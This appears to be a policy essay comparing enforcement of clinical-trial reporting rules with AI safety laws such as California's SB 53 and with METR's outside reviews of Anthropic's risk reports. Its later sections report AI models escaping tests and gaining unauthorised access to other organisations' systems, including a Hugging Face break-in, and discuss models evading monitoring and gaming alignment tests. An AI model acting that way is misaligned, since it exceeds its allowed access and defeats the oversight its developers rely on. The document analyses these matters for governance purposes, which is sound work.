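Reminders can only work on people who forgot a duty, never knew about it, or worry once they learn that somebody has noticed the lapse. Lawyers who advise sponsors, the companies and institutions in charge of trials, think there are many such people. Wicks and Clissold (2026), in *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*, blame most missing results on staff turnover, missed deadlines and confusion about whose job it was. Sometimes the original sponsor no longer exists. Two lawyers quoted by Al-Faruque (2026),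 in *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*, add that researchers tend to focus on journal publication and overlook the separate duty to post results. Lawyers for sponsors have a reason to prefer innocent explanations, but the email trial suggests they are right about some of their clients.

### Registry details for peer reviewers

Jones, Adams and colleagues (2022) tested whether outcome switching falls when reviewers see the registered outcomes while a journal can still ask for changes. Their PRE-REPORT study was a randomised trial at 13 medical journals. Jones had also led the 2015 review of surveys that measured how often papers and registry entries disagreed.

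All 13 journals began with their usual peer review. At randomly assigned times, each switched to sending reviewers a data sheet, which stated whether and when the researchers had registered the trial, when they had begun enrolling patients, and what primary outcome the registry entry named at that point. This design, called a stepped wedge, lets researchers compare journals that have switched with journals that haven't yet, so they don't mistake a general improvement over time for an effect of the data sheets.

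The study covered 419 manuscripts, of which the journals published 173. A published paper counted as a success if its primary outcome matched one clearly defined and registered in advance. Before the switch, 40 of 105 papers (38%) succeeded, compared with 27 of 68 (40%) afterwards. After adjusting for differences between journals and changes over time, the researchers' best estimate was that the data sheets lowered the success rate by six percentage points, with an uncertainty range from a 27-point fall to a 15-point rise. The study therefore rules out a large benefit but not a modest one.

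Part of the explanation may be that the data sheets came after the trials were over. At that point, a reviewer can persuade authors to restore a missing outcome but cannot fix a late or vague registration. Rejecting papers with such registrations was the only way to raise the score, and the data sheet did not require it. Editors make the final decision, and an editor who likes a paper can accept it with the discrepancy intact. COMPare's correction letters faced the same problem after publication.

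### A few formal notices and no fines

The US reporting law is the closest thing medicine has to a test of heavy penalties. It requires sponsors to post results within a year of the primary completion date, when researchers take the last measurement for the primary outcome. It covers most trials of drugs, vaccines and devices regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but not phase 1 trials, which are small early studies that mainly look at safety. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* notes that most of the 500,000 or more studies on the registry in July 2024 fell outside the law.

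The law allows large fines. *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data*, a briefing by the law firm McDermott, describes an initial penalty of up to $10,000 for all the violations in one proceeding. A sponsor that still hasn't complied 30 days after a formal notice can also be fined daily. The daily maximum began at $10,000, and inflation adjustments have raised it to $15,107, according to Greenberg Traurig, another law firm. At that rate, a year of fines could total about $5.5 million for a single trial.

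DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, measured how well this worked. They could write software to identify the trials subject to the law because the 2017 regulation had defined those trials by specific fields in the registry. The law also makes sponsors responsible for keeping their entries accurate, so a sponsor whose trial looks overdue only because of a wrong date has still broken the law.

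By 16 September 2019, 4,209 trials were due to report results. Sponsors had posted results for 40.9% of them on time and 63.8% in total, and had posted none for the other 1,523. The share posted on time had stopped improving in July 2018. Earlier studies had found lower rates, but they included many trials that the law did not cover, so the comparison does not show that the 2017 regulation helped.

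Sponsors in the top quarter by number of registered trials had about 12 times the odds of reporting on time as those in the bottom quarter. Companies did better than universities and hospitals, and the US government did worst, posting results on time for 31.4% of the trials it sponsored. The pattern fits the lawyers' account, since large drug companies employ staff to file results, while a hospital doctor running one trial has no such help.

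The one-year deadline clearly had some influence, since postings rose steeply as it approached, especially among companies. But company trials that missed the deadline were more likely than others to stay unreported. Some of those companies may have gone out of business, and others may have had results they did not want to report.

DeVito and colleagues estimated that strict enforcement could have brought in more than $4 billion in fines by September 2019. They found no public record of the FDA enforcing any part of the regulation. When they asked about this in 2018, an FDA analyst replied that the agency's goal was to "achieve voluntary compliance with the law without having to resort to legal action", and that it would concentrate on higher-risk trials and on sponsors with a pattern of violations.

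The FDA can escalate its enforcement in stages. It first sends a pre-notice, a warning letter that invites the sponsor to correct the problem. If the sponsor does nothing, the agency can issue a formal Notice of Noncompliance, and then a fine. It issued its first formal notice on 27 April 2021, to the drug company Acceleron Pharma, more than 13 years after Congress passed the law. By July 2026, the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page listed eight formal notices, to recipients including companies and individual doctors. The agency issued two more in October, to the drug companies Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*). It had sent Duchesnay a pre-notice first.

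Nobody has paid a fine. The FDA's page listed no penalties in July, and *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities over missing clinical trial*, an article by TranspariMED, a group that campaigns for trial reporting, still reported none in November 2026.

The FDA lists a response letter for six of the first eight notices, dated between three and a half and ten months after the notice. All six dates are well past the 30-day limit, so the agency could probably have started charging daily fines in at least some of these cases. A response letter doesn't prove that the sponsor posted full results.

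The pre-notices may have done more. Wicks and Clissold counted 232 of them between 2013 and April 2026, and only eight cases reached a formal notice in that period. The FDA is supposed to escalate when a sponsor ignores a warning, so most recipients probably posted their results or convinced the agency that the law didn't apply to them. But the FDA may simply not have followed up. The letters carried a more explicit threat than the emails in the trial, but they are much weaker evidence because the agency chose who received them and there was no control group.

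Most sponsors that broke the law never even received a warning. Reshma Ramachandran of Yale and her colleagues established this through a freedom of information request, according to RAPS, an organisation for regulatory professionals. Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, a student-founded campaign group, then petitioned the FDA to publish its pre-notices and impose fines. Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting* said the agency quietly agreed to publish the pre-notices but refused the request for fines, citing its discretion over enforcement.

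TranspariMED explains the lack of fines more sympathetically, arguing that Congress wrote the law badly. FDA staff may have to dig through a trial's files to establish that the law covers it. The registry keeps some regulatory details confidential, so the Oxford software could not use them, and DeVito and colleagues left out any trial whose status depended on them. The job is therefore harder for an agency than the software makes it seem, because an agency has to be sure the law covers a trial before fining anyone over it, whereas a campaigner can skip the doubtful cases.

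The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which runs the registry and funds much of American medical research, can impose a simpler penalty by withholding grants. In 2022 the health department's inspector general audited 72 NIH-funded trials with results due in 2019 and 2020. Researchers had posted results on time for 35, late for 12, and not at all for 25. The auditors found that NIH had taken little enforcement action and had kept funding new research by people whose earlier results were missing.

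The power to fine sponsors went unused for years and did not get most of them to report on time. The fine was large, but the chance of paying it was close to zero, and sponsors could easily have noticed this. The evidence from medicine therefore does not show that fines fail when they are actually imposed.

### The FDA's mass email of 2026

On 30 March 2026 the FDA tried something closer to Maruani's experiment. It emailed more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials that appeared to lack required results or had not finished the registry's quality checks. FDA commissioner Marty Makary accused companies of too often "suppressing unfavorable clinical trial results", but the agency asked only for voluntary compliance. It later told the magazine Undark that this was its first broad, targeted email campaign on the subject, and that automated emails used its resources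 better than reviewing cases one at a time.

TranspariMED had suggested the idea, and its founder, Till Bruckner, expected hundreds of missing results to appear. His guess is reasonable, because if the emails worked as well as Maruani's, about 300 more trials would post results within six months than without them. Sponsors might well be more alarmed by an email from the regulator than by a survey from French academics, but some of these trials had been overdue for years, and their sponsors may be harder to persuade.

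Others wanted tougher enforcement. Christopher Morten, a law professor at New York University who led the petition for fines, worried that the campaign would be "more symbolic than substantive". Holly Fernandez Lynch of the University of Pennsylvania said the FDA should "just drop the hammer".

It will be hard to tell who was right, because the FDA appears to have emailed everyone at once. If it had delayed a randomly chosen half of the emails by six months, it could have measured the effect of a reminder from a regulator at almost no cost. TranspariMED plans to request the list of recipients and check how many have since posted results, but it will have no comparable group of sponsors that did not get the email.

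Even the current rate of compliance is uncertain. In an internal analysis, the FDA found no results for 29.6% of the trials that very probably fell under the law. The law firm King & Spalding notes that the agency did not disclose what period it examined or how many of the trials involved drugs rather than devices. TranspariMED cites a widely used independent tracker, which lists results as missing for only 21.5% of trials.

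Both figures are better than the 36% that DeVito and colleagues found in 2019. But part of that improvement would have happened even if sponsors had become no more punctual, because late results count towards these totals. A trial that was two months overdue in 2019, for example, has had seven more years to post its results.

### Trials whose sponsors needed approval

The law seems to have worked much better on trials that companies submitted to the FDA to get a product approved. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* looked at trials behind new approvals of psychiatric and neurological drugs. Companies had registered 64% of the trials from before the 2007 law took effect and posted results for 10%. They registered and posted results for all 41 trials subject to the law. *Registration, publication, and outcome reporting among pivotal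 clinical trials* found a similar change for high-risk heart devices, where registration rose from 50% to 98% and posting of results from 15% to 84%.

In the drug study, 29 trials from before the law lacked a clearly positive result. Ten of these never appeared in a journal, and seven appeared with a misleading interpretation. After the law, journals published all six such trials, one with a misleading interpretation. Six trials are too few to prove much, but the change is encouraging.

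A company seeking approval has a lot to lose by annoying the FDA, which may be why it complies without being fined. A university researcher who has finished a trial and moved on may never deal with the agency again. But the change may have other causes. The journal editors' registration rule was introduced at about the same time as the law, and both studies cover only approved products, whose makers had favorable results to report.

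These companies were not always prompt either. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, catalogued 6,763 studies linked to new drugs approved between 2016 and 2024, and found that the average time to public posting was more than a year. The registry can grant a delay while a drug is still awaiting approval, so this average does not mean that most of the companies broke the law.

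A decade after the law, posting results as required still did not make journal papers agree with the registry. Talebi, Redberg and Ross (2020), in *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications*, examined large late-stage trials that leading journals had published in 2016 and early 2017. In 74% of them, at least one result on ClinicalTrials.gov differed from the paper, though some of those differences were surely minor.

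### Trackers and Members of Parliament

Because regulators did so little to enforce the rules, the Oxford group began publishing the names of sponsors with missing results. Its US site, *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, run by the Bennett Institute, lists each overdue trial, the sponsor responsible and the number of days since the deadline. It also shows how much the government could have collected in fines and how much it has collected.

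The US tracker had little visible effect at first. It was already running in 2018, but the share of trials reporting on time stayed flat from that July until at least September 2019. There is no particular reason to think the rate would have fallen without the tracker, though it might have.

Europe had a similar rule, and many sponsors there also failed to comply. A 2012 guideline told sponsors to post results on the EU register within 12 months of a trial's end, and they had until December 2016 to clear the backlog. In 2018, Goldacre and colleagues audited the register and launched a tracker. Of 7,274 trials with results due, 49.5% had reported them, according to *Compliance with requirement to report results on the EU Clinical Trials Register* (Wonder, 2018). Companies had posted results for about two-thirds of their trials, while universities and other non-commercial sponsors had posted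 them for only 11%.

Britain's House of Commons Science and Technology Committee published a report on missing trial results in October 2018. Early the next year its chair, Norman Lamb, wrote to universities asking them to improve, and made clear that the committee might publicly question those that lagged behind. A letter from Parliament is harder for a vice-chancellor to ignore than a website, and it tends to reach someone who can assign staff to the problem. *Improving research transparency with individualized report cards* describes the same sequence across Europe, where the tracker and an advocacy campaign eventually led policymakers to demand change, and institutions then improved rapidly.

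That is good evidence that pressure worked, but it doesn't show which source of pressure was responsible. Pressure from the tracker, campaigners, the press and politicians came at roughly the same time, and no group of universities escaped it to serve as a control. The slow start in the United States suggests that a tracker works only if someone with authority acts on it, though the two systems differ in too many ways to be sure.

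The improvement was also narrow. The campaign in Britain concerned trials on the EU register. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* examined leading universities' records on the American registry in October 2020, well after the committee's intervention. The thirty universities had 1,468 overdue trials without results there, about 90% of the total. Only 26 trials had reported in line with the World Health Organization's recommended practice.

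Those universities were mostly not breaking the law. According to the researchers' tracker, only four of the overdue trials fell under the US requirement. The true number was probably higher, because a federal court had ruled that February that the requirement also covered older trials. Some of the missing results may have appeared in journals. But if the pressure had made universities care about reporting results in general, their American entries should have been better. It seems more likely that they improved only the reporting that the committee was counting.

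### Journals as gatekeepers

Medical journal editors stopped considering unregistered trials in 2005. They had leverage that neither the trackers nor the FDA's letters had, because they controlled publication, which researchers wanted. Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005), in *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005*, found that the number of registered trials rose 73% around the editors' deadline, from 13,153 to 22,714 in less than five months.

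There was no control group here either, but thousands of researchers began registering their trials in the summer when the rule took effect, which makes other explanations unlikely. The rule probably increased registration more than any other check in medicine has, and it took almost no effort from the editors, who only had to ask for a registration number.

Journals did not always ask for registration, as the unregistered trials in Mathieu and colleagues' survey show. In the PRE-REPORT study, most published papers still lacked a primary outcome that matched a clear, advance registration, even though leading journals had required registration for well over a decade. The requirement got researchers to register trials, but it did much less to improve what they wrote in the entry or to make them keep to it.

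The difference is partly due to the work involved. An editor's assistant can confirm a registration number in a minute, while checking a trial's outcomes against its registration can take hours, as it did for COMPare. Editors can also easily refuse an unregistered trial, but they may want to publish a registered trial with striking results even if its primary outcome has changed slightly.

The registration rule also had no direct effect on whether trial teams posted their results. A team that never submits a paper about its trial has no reason to fear a journal's refusal. The reporting law exists largely to cover these trials, whose results are the most likely to go unreported.

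### Acceptance before the results exist

Some journals decide whether to publish a study before the researchers collect data. In this format, called a Registered Report, researchers submit their question and methods, reviewers criticise the plan, and the researchers revise it. The journal then promises to publish the study whatever the results, as long as the researchers follow the plan. When the study is finished, reviewers check the paper against the plan they approved.

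Accepting a study's plan before the results are known changes the researchers' incentives as well as the checking. In the ordinary system, a disappointing primary outcome can keep a team from publishing, which gives the team a reason to find a better-looking one. Once a journal has accepted the plan, switching outcomes gains the researchers little and might lose them the acceptance. Reviewers can also reject a vague outcome while there is still time to fix it, which the reviewers in PRE-REPORT could not do.

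Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared all 71 Registered Reports they could find in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis received support in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports.

The gap is enormous, but it doesn't measure the effect of the format alone, because authors choose whether to use it. Someone who has a risky idea or suspects that a famous finding is wrong has more reason to want guaranteed publication than someone who is confident of a positive result. More than half of the Registered Reports were replications of earlier studies, and some of their authors probably expected not to get the original result. Among the reports that tested new ideas, 50% had a positive result, so replications account for only a small part of the gap. The choice of hypothesis could account for more. The researchers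 also found the ordinary papers by searching for phrases such as "test the hypothesis", and papers with that wording may not be typical.

The format looks more promising when compared with van den Akker and colleagues' matched psychology studies, in which pre-registration alone made little difference to the share of positive results. Those researchers had published a plan, but most still had to find a journal willing to publish their results. If the share falls by half when journals also accept papers in advance, that acceptance probably accounts for much of the drop. This is only an inference, because the two projects chose their studies differently.

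Registered Reports remain rare among drug trials, and nobody has shown that they would have the same effect there. A drug company's main reward for a positive result is the right to sell the drug, which no journal can promise in advance.

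## What AI laws and outside reviews enforce so far

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, makes it illegal for a large AI developer to break its own published safety framework. Its full duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

### From company document to legal duty

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework, follow it, and review it every year. According to Brookings, a Washington think tank, the framework must cover, among other things, internal governance, protection of unreleased model weights, and plans for responding to incidents. Before releasing a new model, the developer must also publish a transparency report that describes the model and gives the results of its catastrophic-risk assessments.

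California lets companies decide what to promise. In *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini and Nolan, 2026), Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project said it was "totally up to them to choose what the rules are", as long as they followed them. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this approach because AI changes faster than lawmakers can write detailed rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the law mainly as a way to collect evidence for later policy. Companies choose their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check their claims.

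California's law gives a developer 30 days after a material change to its framework to publish the new version and justify the change. The requirement seems to have improved at least one company's promises. OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework includes no general promise to announce amendments. But in its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to satisfy California's law and the EU's Code of Practice, OpenAI promises to publish and explain any material change within 30 days. Under the law, a developer could still loosen a commitment on the day it releases a model and wait up to 30 days to disclose and explain the change.

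The state has few ways to find out whether a company is following its framework. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Legislators removed the audits to address opponents' concerns, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the law leaves the attorney general dependent on press reports, whistleblower tips and the office's own suspicions.

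Whistleblowers are probably the best of these sources, because they can see what a company leaves out of its reports. SB 53 protects employees who have reasonable cause to believe that their employer has violated the law or endangers the public, according to the law firm ZwillGen. But an employee who suffers retaliation can win only an injunction and legal fees, according to Regulatory Oversight (2025), a legal news site. An employee with valuable company shares would therefore risk a lot for very little compensation.

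If the attorney general finds a violation, the state can sue for up to $1 million, depending on how serious it is (see the Future of Privacy Forum's explainer, *California's SB 53*). From January 2027, the attorney general and the state's Office of Emergency Services must each publish an annual report, and the Office's report will include anonymised totals for safety incidents. Until then, the public has little official information about how the law is working.

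### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same basic design as California's law. The EU's Code of Practice also relies on companies to write their own frameworks, but requires them to tell the regulator more.

| Law or code | Main duties | Who checks | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework, justify material changes, report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Attorney general | January 2026 |
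| New York, RAISE Act | Register with the state, publish a framework, report incidents within 72 hours | Attorney general and an office in the Department of Financial Services | January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar duties, plus an annual independent audit | Outside auditors and the state | January 2027, audits from 2028 |
| EU Code of Practice | Write a framework, assess the risks of each covered model, report to the regulator | The European Commission's AI Office | AI Act duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

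The Paypers (2026) reported in *New York RAISE Act* in November that New York had opened its register. The most important addition comes from Illinois, which is the only state to require annual independent audits of large developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). Illinois will have this routine check two years before California would have had one under the version of SB 53 that its legislators rejected.

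New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU's Code is voluntary, but signing it gives a developer a recognised way to comply with the binding EU AI Act. Under the Act, the Commission can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is more.

For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum EU fine of 3% would be $1.5 billion. In the earlier example, releasing a model a month early was worth $42 million to such a company. A 3% chance of the maximum fine would cancel that gain, while a $1 million fine would offset little of it even if the company were certain to pay. Regulators seldom impose the maximum, so the real deterrent is weaker, but the EU can still fine a company enough to make a breach unprofitable.

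OpenAI's framework also includes some promises that apply only in Europe, not in California. If something such as a serious incident undermines its reasons for considering a model's risks acceptable, the company will reassess the model and update its report to the regulator as appropriate. It will also draw up and carry out a remediation plan if it finds it has not followed the framework.

These state laws may also not last, because Congress can override them. In October 2026 a draft federal bill from Anthropic leaked. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) thought the bill would have displaced so much state law that it was not clearly better than passing nothing.

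### Three releases without risk tiers

In September 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 three times, by releasing a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July, and GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, includes risk tiers from one to three, but none of the safety reports for the three releases assigned the model a tier. This complaint was simpler than the group's February allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex, which depended on an ambiguous table.

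The Midas Project was most concerned about loss of control, the danger that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The framework covers this risk, but OpenAI based its published ratings of these models on its older Preparedness Framework, which has no category for it. The omission stood out after the break-in at Hugging Face that July.

OpenAI told Forlini and Nolan that it was "confident" it had complied. It said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and the newer document explained how its practices fitted particular legal requirements. OpenAI had said the same when it announced the framework in May.

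That reply doesn't settle the matter, because OpenAI names the newer document as its framework under California law. But the document is less definite about tiers than the accusation suggests. OpenAI writes that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and it promises to publish "details of these assessments" at each model's launch, in the system card or elsewhere. It does not explicitly promise to publish a tier for each model. The document lists no tiers for harmful manipulation, and its tiers for loss of control are mostly exploratory.

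The missing tier makes little practical difference for cyberattacks. Tier 3 has almost the same wording as the Critical threshold in the Preparedness Framework, so anyone who knew OpenAI had rated Astra Critical could work out its tier. The same is true of biology, where Tier 2's description closely matches the older framework's High threshold.

Nobody can do this for loss of control, because it has no older rating to translate. OpenAI describes a Tier 2 model as about as capable as a human expert on long, complex tasks, and able to "reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods". At Tier 3, people cannot reliably tell whether the model is evading their control, even by monitoring its chain of thought. Astra's safety report includes mixed results on how well monitoring works, which a reader could use to argue for Tier 2, or perhaps Tier 3. OpenAI published the results without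 saying which tier they supported.

The Midas Project's best argument relies on another sentence in the framework, where OpenAI says it currently estimates how severe and how likely the harm from loss of control would be. If OpenAI made such an estimate for Astra, it should have published some details, and if it made none, it did not do what the framework describes. OpenAI could reply that the monitoring results are the details it promised, and a court might accept that. But OpenAI has not publicly made this argument, and it would be odd to publish the evidence for a risk estimate without the estimate.

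OpenAI probably failed to do what an ordinary reader of the framework would expect, though it may not have broken the law. The case is uncertain because the framework's wording is vague, and SB 53 makes a company's promises enforceable without making them clearer. SaferAI's assessors complained about similar wording in their review of twelve frameworks.

A victory for the Midas Project might also change little. If a court counted each release as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $3 million, about what a company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in every half hour. Forlini and Nolan wrote that OpenAI had committed to particular safeguards for each tier, but the framework lists none and promises only "appropriate" measures for every model. OpenAI could therefore publish a Tier 2 rating for loss of control and carry on as before. The rating would still be useful because it would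 tell OpenAI's customers and regulators how dangerous the company thinks the model is.

California's attorney general does not appear to have taken any public action over the September or February complaint. The law is less than a year old, and the FDA took more than 13 years to issue its first formal notice over missing trial results, so it is too early to conclude that California won't enforce it. But developers watching these two cases have so far seen no legal consequences.

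### The break-in that did not count

SB 53's incident rules did not cover the break-in at Hugging Face, the most serious publicly known incident of the law's first year. The state said the break-in did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), an article in the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

The reason seems to lie in how the law defines a critical safety incident. Regulatory Oversight lists four kinds:

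- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside testing, in a way that significantly raises catastrophic risk

No injuries were reported at Hugging Face, and the damage was far below the law's threshold for a catastrophe, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. That leaves only the fourth kind, and OpenAI was testing the models when they escaped.

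Exempting tests makes some sense. Developers deliberately provoke bad behaviour in order to study it, and a state office that received a report each time would soon stop reading them. But the effects of a test can spread beyond it, as in the Hugging Face incident, where behaviour that began in a test reached another company's systems. A better rule would exempt tests only while their effects remain inside the developer's own test environment.

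Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which the company's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic notified the affected organisations and published its findings, but SB 53 probably didn't require it to report any of the four to the state, because of the same gap.

When the rules miss events like these, the state learns only what companies choose to disclose. The companies disclosed a good deal in these cases, but a company with a less newsworthy victim might have been tempted to keep quiet. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, notes that governments still disagree about key definitions in AI law, which can look minor but have held up legislation. In this case, a definition determined whether California's emergency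 office received a report on a break-in by AI models.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed SB 1047, Wiener's original, stricter bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. OpenAI opposed SB 53 before it passed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*), but in August 2026 it asked the state to amend the law to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Ziosi and colleagues also advise California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

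### Reviews of compliance and of adequacy

California dropped mandatory audits, so the most detailed outside checks so far are ones that developers have agreed to. A company could pass a compliance review by following a weak plan exactly, though a review of the plan's adequacy should catch the weakness. It could also fail a compliance review while managing its risks well, perhaps because it replaced a bad test without first amending the plan.

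In 2025, Homewood, Williams and colleagues proposed ways to decide who should do a compliance review, what the reviewer may see, how to judge compliance, what to publish, how the findings should affect later decisions, and when to hold the review. For each decision, they suggest a minimalist approach, a more ambitious one and a comprehensive one, so a company can start small. They also acknowledge drawbacks. Reviewers might leak secrets, the work takes staff time and money, and a bad result can damage a company's reputation even if the lapse was trivial.

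A reviewer who reads only what the company supplies can confirm that a required report exists and that its reasoning is coherent, but needs test logs, internal messages and private interviews with staff to find out whether the report is true. For example, a reviewer can use a dated log to check within minutes whether the company ran a test "before deployment" as promised, but it is nearly impossible to check this from a polished summary.

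A reviewer's independence depends partly on money and partly on who chooses the reviewer. A developer that picks a new reviewer each year can drop one that was too critical. Qualified people are also scarce and change jobs often. One person who worked on *Trust but Verify* has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third California's emergency office, which receives the incident reports. Moves like these needn't corrupt anyone, but a reviewer may hesitate to offend a likely future employer.

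A company that announces only that a review took place tells outsiders almost nothing, since they can't know what the reviewer found. Publishing the full findings gives outsiders the most information but may expose security weaknesses or commercial secrets. A sensible compromise is to let the reviewer publish its own conclusions, along with what the company removed and whether it mattered. METR has since used an arrangement much like this.

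### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, starting with a pilot in October 2025. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) supported the claim that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage. Anthropic had shared redacted and unredacted drafts with METR, along with other internal material. Early in 2026, METR tried a broader exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the exercise, which examined whether AI agents working inside these companies might escape their developers' control.

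These reviews mainly assess adequacy. METR looks first at whether a company's argument for low risk is convincing, and only second at whether the company followed its own rules.

The October 2026 review shows what a reviewer can do with little access. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. According to the report, the models probably lack strong covert abilities, the misalignment Anthropic knows about is unlikely to do much harm, and undetected severe misalignment is very unlikely. Even if some of this is wrong, monitoring and other barriers would probably limit the damage.

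Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". They could judge whether Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusions, but could not independently check whether it was accurate or complete.

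Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if it existed. This is weak reassurance because capabilities are improving quickly. If the models become better at covert action while Anthropic's methods stay the same, the main reason for agreeing with the company disappears.

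Even limited access changed the reviewers' assessment. Jurkovic and colleagues saw examples in the internal report that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these suggested that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

On 15 October, five days before that review appeared, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. METR's next two publications, on 5 November, drew on much more evidence. They concern a different danger, that AI models could take over so much of AI research that progress becomes too fast for anyone to manage.

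| | October review | November reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Misaligned models | AI models that automate AI research |
| What METR saw | Anthropic's internal risk report | The internal report and extensive other private data |
| Anthropic's control over the text | Could veto or redact it | Could redact private information, and METR could say that it had |
| What Anthropic removed | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative about the pace of research |
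| METR's view of the risk | Probably low, mainly because capabilities were limited | Low, but the models may have crossed an early-warning threshold |

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. This is important evidence on whether protocols work, because an outside reviewer with private data publicly questioned a developer's judgment that its own models were below a threshold.

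METR did not say that the models had definitely crossed the threshold. In the companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR wrote that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both significantly uncertain about how to interpret the evidence. This uncertainty is to be expected, because the threshold is defined by a doubling in the rate of AI progress, which test scores don't measure directly.

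The redactions make it hard for anyone else to assess the evidence. Anthropic said it had removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster, which is a reasonable concern when the subject is how to speed up AI research. METR published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing but have to take METR's word for what it showed. METR had deeper access than in October, so its judgement was better informed, but the public is less able to check it. In October, METR could publish everything it wanted to.

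Another objection is that nobody yet knows how to do these reviews well. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra supports outside checks but worries that talk of auditing is premature. Companies seldom make structured claims about safety that an auditor could check, and there is no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. A model may score well on an alignment test only because training taught it to do well on such tests. Cotra's worry applies most strongly to reviews of adequacy. A reviewer needs no new science to establish whether a company published a report on time, or stopped a training run when it had promised to.

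### Gaps, payment and influence

Much of what developers promise still goes unchecked. METR's two autumn reviews covered only Anthropic's sections on misalignment and automated research. Anthropic may fill some of the gaps, since it is working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and is talking to other organisations, including Hugging Face. OpenAI has more discretion, because its framework states only that it "may" seek outside experts' views. No outside reviewer has publicly tested whether OpenAI halted as much of Astra's development as its protocol required, or whether the unpublished safeguards report justified the release. In the Midas Project's July account of broken commitments, Gallagher complains that companies both write the standards for their work and judge whether they have met them.

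Payment of outside evaluators is less transparent than it should be. METR is a nonprofit that asks for donations. It has said in the past that it does not take money from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free model access and computing credits. Accenture is a commercial firm and presumably charges for its work. Anthropic's October announcement says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess, or depend on it financially or operationally. This is a good rule, but a consultancy could follow it and still have a reason to be lenient if it hopes for more business from Anthropic.

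The same problem could arise in Illinois. If developers hire and pay their own auditors, as companies do for financial audits, an auditor that wants next year's contract has a reason not to find too many problems. A regulator could instead assign the auditors and charge developers a fee, so that auditors wouldn't depend on developers for future contracts.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust provides another possible check, but it has been little used. The Trust can now request outside reviews of risk reports but, according to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*, had not requested one for the August report. METR's reviews happened because Anthropic's management agreed to them, and management could presumably refuse next time. Several companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators when they joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and that pledge would make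 it more awkward for any of them to stop.

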